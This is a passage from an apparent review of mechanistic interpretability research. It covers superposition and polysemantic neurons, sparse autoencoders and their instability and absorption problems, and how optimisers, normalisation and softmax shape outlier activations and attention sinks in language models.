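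Elhage and colleagues argued mainly that superposition is consistent with observations of real networks. Real layers contain both neurons that respond to a single feature and neurons that mix several, as the absolute-value network does. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons increases in later layers, where the features are more specific and presumably rarer. They had also found the first MLP layer of transformers extremely polysemantic, which makes sense if that layer distinguishes between rare readings of a token, such as "die" in English and in German. These observations support the hypothesis, but the team already knew of them when it designed the toy model, and some would fit other explanations too.

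In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a version of the toy network with up to 10,240 features. When the network represented only the most frequent features, the way its loss fell with width depended on how quickly feature frequencies dropped off. When it represented all the features in overlapping directions, which is called strong superposition, its loss was inversely proportional to its width m for a wide range of frequency distributions. This is because the squared overlap between many vectors packed into m dimensions scales as 1/m. The paper reports that four families of open language models show strong superposition and match the predicted scaling.

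This evidence concerns the vectors that represent tokens at the entrance and exit of the residual stream, and it doesn't bear directly on MLP neurons. A model with 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions has to overlap some of these vectors, so the match in how the loss scales is more informative than the overlap itself. Other theories also explain why larger models have a lower loss. Liu and colleagues could also increase or decrease superposition in the toy network through weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, so the data's sparsity is not the only thing that determines how much superposition a network has.

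### Other reasons why a neuron may be mixed

Researchers had described polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things, well before 2022. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, and neuroscientists call the property mixed selectivity. Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it in at least three ways.

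Neurons can also mix features because the features' directions are rotated relative to the neurons' axes. If two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't interfere and there are enough dimensions for both. We would expect this in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues consider it surprising in a layer with an elementwise nonlinearity, so they interpret the mixed neurons in the early layers of the Pythia models as evidence of superposition. Their inference depends on the nonlinearity favoring aligned features strongly enough that training aligns them with neurons whenever there is room, as it did in the toy networks.

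*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed that mixed neurons can arise by chance even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Random initial weights make one neuron slightly more responsive to a given feature than the other neurons are. If training rewards sparse activations, that neuron tends to become the only one representing the feature. Two unrelated features may happen to start with the same most responsive neuron, with one exciting it and the other inhibiting it. The output ReLUs can then distinguish the features by sign, and training does not separate them as long as they are rarely active together.

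With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair shares a favourite neuron with probability 1/m, and half of the pairs that do have opposite signs. So 256 features should produce about 64 such collisions among 256 neurons, and still about 4 among 4,096 neurons. If superposition were the only cause, the wider layer would have given every feature its own neuron. Lecomte and colleagues present these chance collisions as a cause that can operate alongside superposition.

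A neuron that is active on "bank" both in a text about loans and in a text about rivers looks polysemantic if we label texts by meaning, but it may be responding to the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) measured how much the MLP activations of nine language models overlap between pairs of sentences, using 407 words with several senses. In every model, the overlap was greater for the same word used in two different senses than for two different words with the same sense. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

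Among GPT-2 neurons that a standard measure flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the activating pairs of inputs shared a word, though this figure covers only ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the measure for this, 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one layer lost the label, and 10.4% on average over all layers. They consider this a lower bound because they corrected only for the 50 neurons most closely tied to each word. Even so, shared word forms have so far explained only a modest part of the mixing, so most flagged neurons still need another explanation.

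A direct test of superposition would check whether a trained layer represents more features than it has neurons. Sparse autoencoders can find far more directions than a layer has neurons, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, cautions that such methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition, and concludes that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

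## Sparse dictionaries trained to replace neurons

If a layer stores rare features along directions that each involve several neurons, a program might recover those directions from the activations alone, without anyone naming a concept first. Dictionary learning is an old technique for this that looks for a set of directions, called a dictionary, such that every vector in a large collection is close to a weighted sum of a few of them. Since 2023, researchers applying it to language models have mostly used a simple version, the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

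### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run a trained language model on a large amount of text, save the vector x at one place in the model for every token, and train a small network to rebuild those vectors. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this form:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = b_d + W_d f

The encoder matrix W_e has one row for each learned feature, and f_i is the activation of feature i. The decoder matrix W_d has one column for each learned feature, a direction d_i of length 1. The vectors b_d and b_e are learned constants. The network thus rebuilds x as b_d + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …, and training minimises the average of

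L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

The penalty matters because a dictionary usually has more directions than x has numbers, so there are many ways to write the same x. For example, the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) lie 120° apart in a plane and add up to zero. The vector (−1, 1.73) can therefore be written as twice the second direction, or as the first plus three times the second plus the third. Both versions rebuild it exactly, but the penalty is 2λ with one active feature and 5λ with three, so training favours using one.

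The penalty also shrinks the activations. If x is 5 times a single direction, the loss for an activation f is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the autoencoder returns 4.5. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys later designs that avoid this shrinkage. One of them, the TopK autoencoder, keeps a fixed number k of activations for each input. The results depend on the choice of k, and nobody knows the right value for a language model. In a synthetic test with 128 known features, which the survey takes from Chen and colleagues, a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 and 23.4% with k = 50.

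Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) even though stronger dictionary-learning algorithms exist, partly because it can handle billions of examples and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features the model can't access. An SAE's encoder is a matrix followed by a ReLU, much like the MLP layer it is trained on.

### A dictionary for 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues started with a transformer that has one attention layer and one ReLU MLP layer of 512 neurons. It was the simplest model that the methods of 2021 could not handle, because the MLP layer prevents multiplying out the matrices as Elhage and colleagues had done. Bricken and colleagues described the MLP activations as the ones "we can't avoid needing to decompose". One practical advantage of a one-layer model is that a feature's effect on the logits is nearly linear, so multiplying its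 direction by the output weights and the unembedding gives a good estimate of which tokens it promotes.

They had first tried training models with sparse activations so that each neuron would have one meaning. This failed even when only one neuron could be active at a time, and a small example shows why. Suppose a text has one of four equally likely properties, A to D, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off.

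| The neuron is on for | What the model predicts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| A only | A when on, an even guess among B, C and D when off | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | an even guess between A and B when on, between C and D when off | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

A neuron with two meanings can give better predictions than one with a single meaning, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model unchanged and decomposed its activations after training.

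They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were never active in 100 million tokens and another 292 hardly ever were, so they set both groups aside.

One of the remaining features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% at the feature's lowest activations to 98% at activations above 5. The feature's direction has a coefficient of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. The team searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found Arabic in only one, so a neuron-by-neuron survey like those in the previous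 sections would have missed this property.

To compare typical features with typical neurons, Adam Jermyn, one of the team, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from 11 evenly spaced intervals across the whole range of activations, not only the strongest ones. He gave higher scores when he had a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the activating text and the tokens promoted. Two larger tests supported the same conclusion. In the first, a language model used an explanation of each feature or neuron to guess which tokens it promotes. In the second, the team looked for each one's closest match in another transformer, trained from a different random start.

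| Test | Learned features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median score from the blinded scorer | 12 | 0 |
| Accuracy in guessing promoted tokens (chance is 50%) | 74% | 58% |
| Median activation correlation with the closest match in a second transformer | 0.72 | 0.46 |

A score of 0 means that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about the neuron, and the team considered anything that scored above 8 quite interpretable. Jermyn was the only scorer and also an author, but the automated results make it unlikely that the gap is due to his scoring.

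It is less clear how much of the layer the features explain. Replacing the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 21% as much as removing the MLP layer would. By this measure, the dictionary recovers 79% of what the layer contributes, and the largest one recovers 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against relying on such figures because they expected many rare features to each account for very little of the loss, and because some features were probably still mixed at low activations.

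### The move to the residual stream

A month earlier, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had applied much the same method mainly to residual streams, in two small Pythia models with 512 and 1,024 numbers per token. Their autoencoder used the same matrix for encoding and decoding, so that each feature reads and writes the same direction. They scored features with the explain-and-simulate method of Bills and colleagues and compared them with four alternatives:

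- the stream's native axes
- random directions
- principal components (directions of greatest variation)
- independent components, directions chosen so that activations along them are as far as possible from a bell curve

In the early layers of the smaller model, the learned features scored far higher than all four alternatives. By layer 4 they scored about the same as the independent components, and in the final layer they scored barely higher than the alternatives. Scores varied widely between features. The first five in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

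Cunningham and colleagues found that the residual stream's native axes were no more interpretable than random directions, and the rotation argument gives no reason to expect otherwise. Since hardly anyone expected those axes to mean anything, outperforming them is weaker evidence for a dictionary than outperforming the neurons in the 512-neuron layer. Researchers had long hoped that each neuron would stand for something, and neurons were the best unit anybody had proposed. In the residual stream, independent components are a more demanding comparison than the axes, and the dictionary's advantage over them shrank with depth.

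Cunningham and colleagues also trained dictionaries on MLP activations. Many of the features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were never active. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features might be active enough to score, except in the early layers. So their method couldn't reliably find more features than neurons in MLP layers, where superposition was supposed to explain why single neurons respond to unrelated inputs. In the residual stream, features were about as interpretable when the dictionary had only half as many directions as the stream has dimensions. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a layer holds more features than dimensions.

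In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They again chose the residual stream, halfway through the model, partly because it is narrower than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. The stream should also help with features spread over several layers, because it contains the sum of what those layers have written. Finally, they expected to find abstract features in the middle of the model. None of these reasons depends on the axes, and a dictionary of the stream describes what has accumulated there, whichever layer computed it.

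| Features in the dictionary | Never active in 10 million tokens | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | about 65% | 11.7 million |

Each dictionary used fewer than 300 features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the stream. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, though the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Its strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge, and the weaker ones included similar bridges and other landmarks. Templeton and colleagues chose examples like this because they were easy to describe, and presented them as proof that interpretable features exist in a large model, which is a weaker claim than saying that most features are interpretable.

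A third kind of dictionary uses the MLP output, whose axes are as arbitrary as the residual stream's. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work on tracing computations used the coordinates of this output in place of neurons. Features that outperform those coordinates haven't been shown to outperform neurons either.

### Different runs learn different features

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two such SAEs, each with 131,000 features, for an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features appeared in both. They saw the same effect in three language models and several types of autoencoder. The older type, which uses a sparsity penalty, learned more consistent features between training runs than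 TopK, even at equal sparsity.

In larger dictionaries, a smaller share of features seems to recur across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders, sparse dictionaries that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. About 9,800 of 32,000 features (30%) had a close match in a second run, compared with 22,000 of a million (about 2%). In the smaller dictionary, more than three quarters of the matched features were near-copies of single neurons.

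Bricken and colleagues took the recurrence of features across two transformers as a sign that features exist beyond any one model. Their median correlation of 0.72 isn't directly comparable with a share of matched features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is useful for breaking up the activation space but shouldn't be read as the list of features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each feature has a similar counterpart in another training run. Stable features accounted for most of what mattered for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. The paper also shows, in a synthetic model, that different runs can find the same subspace but divide it up differently.

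This could happen if, for example, a model stored the time of day as an angle in a plane and all times were equally common. One run might cover the plane with four directions at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and another with four at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Both have the same loss, because rotating the plane turns one set into the other. Yet the closest directions from the two runs have a cosine of only 0.71, so a feature-by-feature comparison could report no matches. This is the rotation symmetry of the residual stream, confined to a plane. The reply therefore justifies interpreting the subspace, but not naming each direction in it.

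### Features that split and absorb one another

Enlarging a dictionary also changes its features. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, in their 512-feature dictionary, three in the dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. In one large dictionary, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. They call this feature splitting. They conjectured that a smaller dictionary summarises an ideal, larger set of features, in which case the exact size matters less than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction with no obvious best point, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition.

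Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described, is harder to dismiss, because the sparsity penalty rewards it directly. Suppose that a model represents "French" along (1, 0) and "recipe" along (0, 1), and that every recipe in the data is French. Consider two dictionaries:

| Text | Vector | Activations for directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Activations for directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
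|---|---|---|---|
| French news | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| French recipe | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both vectors exactly. On the recipe, the first has a penalty of 2λ and the second 1.41λ, so the penalty pushes training toward the second. An encoder with the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1.41) produces the second dictionary's activations. That dictionary's first feature looks like a French detector but is inactive on every French recipe, because the recipe feature has absorbed the French component.

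Anybody who used this feature to monitor a model for French text would miss those cases, and looking at the feature's strongest examples would not reveal the problem. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature has a similar gap. In several examples it was inactive on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where another Arabic feature was active instead.

### Dictionaries for transformers that have learned nothing

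A dictionary might look interpretable because of patterns in the text, regardless of what the language model has learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer and trained an SAE on the result. Many features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team couldn't make sense of them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

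Heap and colleagues later ran a larger comparison between trained transformers and ones with randomised weights. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the dictionaries got similar overall interpretability scores in several of the settings tested. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because they measure different things. A feature that is active only on the token "span" is easy to explain and will get a high automated score, but even random weights give each token its own vector. A high average score, one of the most common kinds of evidence offered for SAEs, therefore can't show that a dictionary has found anything the model learned.

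Tests of what a feature does are less open to the objection that the feature comes from the autoencoder's training rather than from the model. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on the weights that come after them, so if a feature's direction also promotes the right tokens, that has to come from the model. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature promotes Arabic characters, and removing it made the model worse at predicting them.

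### Dictionaries against simple probes

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested probes on SAE features in 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski's summary, these probes did no better than ordinary logistic regression on the original activations, although a dictionary that has separated out a model's concepts should be a good starting point for detecting one of them.

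Some earlier studies had found an advantage for SAEs, and Lamsiyah and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the baseline. A probe that pools SAE features over all the tokens uses information from the whole text, while an ordinary probe on the last token uses only one vector. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probe learn which tokens to attend to, the apparent advantage of the pooled SAE probes shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the studies also differ in model, data and choice of features, so the baseline may not explain all of the disagreement.

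The result damages the case for sparse dictionaries but doesn't refute the idea. An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack, and a probe with enough labels can find the best direction for its task directly. Having the right direction already in the dictionary could still have given it an advantage, but it didn't do better on these tasks.

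SAEs have also performed poorly at steering. AxBench found them uncompetitive, and a later benchmark from 2026 tested ways to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Steering with a difference of means in the residual stream scored 84.5, while the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the dictionary may not be the only cause of the gap.

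Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct the stream imperfectly. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the stream at layer 2 of their smaller model with the autoencoder's version, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 25 to 40. Researchers editing a feature can avoid this problem by adding only the change, W_d (f′ − f), to the original vector. This preserves the part of the vector that the dictionary failed to capture, but that part remains unexplained.

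### Where researchers used them in 2026

After reviewing 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe for a known target and with directions in the original activations for steering. They see a stronger case for an SAE when a reusable list of features allows discovery or comparison across many questions, which labelled methods can't offer. For example, one of Bricken and colleagues' three base64 features seemed to follow no rule until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to those containing readable text, anuance nobody would have trained a probe to detect.

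Anthropic, which published both of the largest studies described here, still presents the method as a success. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026), a May 2026 reissue of the Claude 3 Sonnet work, presents it as a demonstration that SAEs extend to a production-scale model. Shabalin and Piotrowski, from Anthropic's fellowship programme and the company itself, reported more mixed results the same year. They found that transcoders rebuild an MLP layer's output more accurately than its most active neurons do, and are better at picking out very specific concepts, such as particular two-word phrases, but that much of the extra accuracy made no difference to the model's predictions.

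## Retraining experiments on the optimiser, the normalisation and the activation function

Researchers who train sparse dictionaries leave the language model unchanged, but others have retrained models with one component changed to find out what makes a model favour some axes over others. Much of this work followed from a discovery in 2022, which the rotation argument doesn't predict.

### A few coordinates with very large values

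In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to save memory by running language models with 8-bit numbers. The simplest method finds the largest absolute value in a set of numbers, divides the range between zero and that value into 127 equal steps on each side of zero, and rounds every number to the nearest step. If the largest value is 3, 0.2 becomes 0.19, but if it is 60, the steps are so wide that 0.2 becomes 0.

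Methods like this failed on models with several billion parameters, because a few coordinates of the vectors entering each layer held values up to 20 times larger than the others. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, one text produced about 150,000 of these outliers, all in the same 6 coordinates. Setting those 6 coordinates to zero raised the model's perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing 6 random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%. Dettmers and colleagues solved the problem by keeping the outlier coordinates in 16-bit precision.

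The same few coordinates of the residual stream stand out on every text. This would not happen if the stream's axes were arbitrary, because even a very strong feature would then be spread thinly over all the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues studied this in 2023 in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a test batch of 131,072 tokens.

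### Measuring outliers with kurtosis

The cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, so the team looked for a more general measure. They chose kurtosis, which is large when a few values lie far from the rest. For a stream vector with coordinates x_i and mean μ, it is

κ = mean of (x_i − μ)⁴ / (mean of (x_i − μ)²)²

If the axes are arbitrary, the kurtosis κ should be about 3. Drawing each coordinate from the same normal distribution and rescaling the result to length 1 gives a random direction. If a stream vector is the sum of many features along such directions, each of its coordinates is a sum of normally distributed values and therefore also follows a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3.

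| Stream vector with 1,280 coordinates | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| every coordinate drawn from the same bell curve | about 3 |
| the same, with one coordinate set to 20 times the typical size | about 74 |
| everything in one coordinate | about 1,278 |

The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the team applied a random rotation to the same recorded vectors.

A kurtosis above 3 indicates that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that they are arbitrary, because the features' activations could follow a bell curve. The second row of the table shows that one outlier is enough to produce a high kurtosis, so determining whether the other 1,279 coordinates carry any meaning takes a different kind of test.

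### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Because LayerNorm's gains depend on the axes, Elhage and colleagues tested whether it caused the outliers by training a model with the single-scale RMSNorm instead. This model performed as well as the original, and its kurtosis was, if anything, higher. LayerNorm's dependence on the axes was therefore not needed to produce the outliers.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding as another cause. Computers store a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a very large one loses some of the small number's digits. A model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained RMSNorm model had almost no effect on its loss, so the finished model doesn't rely on its axes in this way.

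Rounding could still have mattered during training, so the team trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, all layers multiplied their input from the stream by the same rotation R and their output by R^T. In the second, every read and every write had its own rotation. Each model has two sets of coordinates, those of the stream and those in which a layer's weights are stored.

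| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's coordinates | Kurtosis in the layers' coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | far above 3 | the same coordinates |
| One shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | about as high as in the ordinary model |
| Separate rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

When all layers share a rotation, R and R^T cancel. If two layers write R^T a and R^T b, the next one reads R(R^T a + R^T b) = a + b, as in an ordinary model. With perfect arithmetic the two models would train identically, and they differ only in that the rotated model adds a and b in rotated coordinates. The outliers still appeared in the layers' coordinates, so rounding in those additions can't be the cause.

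The separate rotations don't cancel, so the layers share no axes, and the outliers almost disappeared. Outliers seem to build up when many layers store their weights in the same coordinates. Both rotated models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one, so a transformer doesn't need outliers on its axes to perform well.

This left the optimiser. Almost everyone trains language models with Adam or a variant of it, and Adam rescales the update to each weight separately. It was the strongest remaining operation that depended on the axes, but Elhage and colleagues had reached it by elimination and said they couldn't conclusively show that it was the cause.

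### Why SGD respects rotations and Adam does not

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes a weight matrix W in proportion to its gradient G, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight:

W ← W − ηG

Here η is the learning rate. Adam, as *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) sets it out, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

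m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

The formula leaves out a correction for the first steps. β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients a larger step than SGD would.

Suppose we train a rotated copy of a model, in which RW replaces each matrix W that writes to the stream and R is a rotation. If the gradient for W is G, the gradient for RW is RG. An SGD step with learning rate η gives RW − ηRG = R(W − ηG), so the copy stays a rotated copy throughout training. Adam squares each entry of the gradient separately, and squaring the entries of RG doesn't generally give R times the squared entries of G, so the copy doesn't generally stay a rotated copy.

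The invented French direction, (0.6, 0.8), shows the difference. Suppose that the loss falls fastest when a neuron's output weights move along it. In the rotated copy, French is the first axis. With η = 1, the first step is:

| | Direction of fastest improvement | SGD's step | Adam's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) |
| Rotated copy | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
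| Rotated copy's step, turned back | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

On its first step, Adam moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by the same amount. It therefore moves the original model's weights along (1, 1), which is partly the formality direction, and the copy's weights along the French direction alone. From then on the two models differ. The example explains why Adam can favour the native axes, but not why this should lead to a few enormous coordinates.

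### Retraining with other optimisers

Researchers tested the suspicion directly by training a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories. According to the summary in *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to compress, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed much lower with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

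Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared more optimisers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters and designed a variant of Adam called OrthoAdam. It applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient, then Adam's rescaling, and rotates the resulting step back. This keeps Adam's speed, but the rescaling no longer acts along the axes in which the model's weights are stored.

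| Optimiser | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSProp (rescales like Adam, without averaging the gradient) | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |

The OrthoAdam row is the most informative, because models trained with SGD differ from the others in more than their axes. SGD needs far more steps, and without momentum it produced a much worse model. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) addresses this problem by comparing the optimisers on a small image classifier that SGD trained as fast as Adam, and Adam still produced higher kurtosis.

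All the rows above come from models with a single-scale RMSNorm. When Kaul and colleagues restored a separate gain for each coordinate, kurtosis with OrthoAdam rose from 3.0 to 380.9, and with LayerNorm it was 188.4. The 2023 experiments had shown that outliers can arise without these gains, and this result shows that the gains can also produce outliers when the optimiser doesn't favour the native axes.

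Some newer optimisers should avoid the problem by design. Muon, which *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) contrasts with Adam, rescales along the main directions of the whole gradient matrix and not weight by weight. If M is the running total of gradients, its step is proportional to

O = (M Mᵀ)^(−1/2) M

Replacing M with RM turns O into RO, so the step rotates with the model. *Muon-C* (2026) proves more generally that rotating the rows or columns of M doesn't alter the direction of Muon's step. But engineers usually train the embeddings and other non-matrix weights of a Muon model with Adam, and the embeddings are the first thing written to the stream. Muon should therefore weaken the preference for the native axes but may not remove it.

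The available measurements are weak evidence either way. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports the kurtosis of activations after fine-tuning on eight benchmarks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two and about equal on two. Fine-tuning starts from a model whose axes earlier training has already shaped, so the results provide little evidence about training from scratch.

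The evidence is better for Shampoo and SOAP, which also use the whole gradient matrix. *ARO* describes SOAP as applying Adam's rescaling in coordinates computed from the gradients, so the coordinates rotate with the model. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) proves that when a problem is rotated, Shampoo and SOAP can both reach the correspondingly rotated solution. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* found both less prone to outliers than Adam.

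### What the outliers do

Zeroing six outlier coordinates ruins a model, which would be strange if the outliers were only a by-product of the optimiser. Another line of work treats them as functional. It focuses on massive activations, the most extreme outliers, which appear on only a few tokens, usually the first token of a text or a punctuation mark.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues at New York University traced huge activation values through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers write these values into a few coordinates of the residual stream, where they stay through most of the network until one or a few late layers cancel them. In seven models, at least 98% of the vocabulary triggered these values when placed at the start of a text, so the choice of first word hardly matters.

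Normalisation then turns these tokens into nearly the same vector. For example, if we add a third coordinate of 1,000 to two of the invented texts, (3, 4) and (−1, 7), and scale them to length 1, they become (0.003, 0.004, 1.000) and (−0.001, 0.007, 1.000). Their cosine similarity rises from 0.71 to above 0.9999. Every later layer receives an almost constant vector, which Sun and colleagues compare to an extra set of model parameters.

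Attention heads can use such a constant. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads then put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) cites Gu and colleagues' earlier explanation that these sinks act as keys that carry no information and arise because the softmax couples all the attention weights.

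Researchers still disagree about how massive activations arise. Sun and colleagues argue that the gated MLP layer behaves almost like a product of two dot products for these tokens, so its output grows with the square of the token's match to a trigger direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that this approximation holds in only a few models. It finds that massive activations appear once a single coordinate of the layer's input passes some threshold.

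Kaul and colleagues tested the role of attention by changing the softmax so that a head can attend to nothing:

softmax-1(x_i) = exp(x_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(x_j))

If all nine available tokens have a score of −5, the usual softmax still gives them 100% of the attention in total, while softmax-1 gives them about 6%. The experiments combined softmax-1 with OrthoAdam in two kinds of model, each with 130 million parameters. The table gives kurtosis on the first token and on the other tokens.

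| Change | GPT-2 type: first token | GPT-2 type: others | Llama type: first token | Llama type: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Kaul and colleagues concluded that the attention sinks and the outliers across all tokens are unrelated and need separate remedies. The GPT-2 results mostly support this, since softmax-1 reduced the outliers on the first token and OrthoAdam reduced the rest. But in the Llama results, neither change alone reduced the outliers on later tokens, while both together almost removed them, so the causes evidently interact there.

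The OrthoAdam row also limits how much we can attribute to Adam, because the first token's kurtosis stayed above 400 even though the optimiser no longer favoured the native axes. The softmax explains why a model would learn a large constant vector on that token. It doesn't explain why the vector lies on a few native axes, because the softmax acts on attention scores, which are the same after any rotation of the stream.

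Function and training by-product are still compatible explanations. A trained model can depend on its outliers even though an equally good model could do without them. Kaul and colleagues' largest GPT-2 model, with 1.4 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 13.4 with outliers and 13.3 without. Sun and colleagues found the same when they trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and varied the normalisation:

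| Normalisation | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Before each layer, as in Llama | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Before and after each layer | 9.8 | 520 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead | 10.0 | 153 |

All three models developed attention sinks, so attention sinks don't require massive activations. A privileged basis also doesn't guarantee large outliers. The function in the last row acts on each stream coordinate separately, which gives the stream a privileged basis in the 2021 sense, but that model has the smallest outliers of the three.

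### An activation function meant to make neurons readable

The experiments so far changed a model to explain an oddity in the stream. Anthropic had earlier tried changing the MLP layer so that its neurons would be easier to understand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with an activation function they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

The softmax weights each neuron's activation relative to the others, so SoLU largely preserves a feature on one neuron and suppresses a feature spread over several. For instance, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1.

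Using the softmax linear unit (SoLU) as the activation function made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. With a LayerNorm added after SoLU, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

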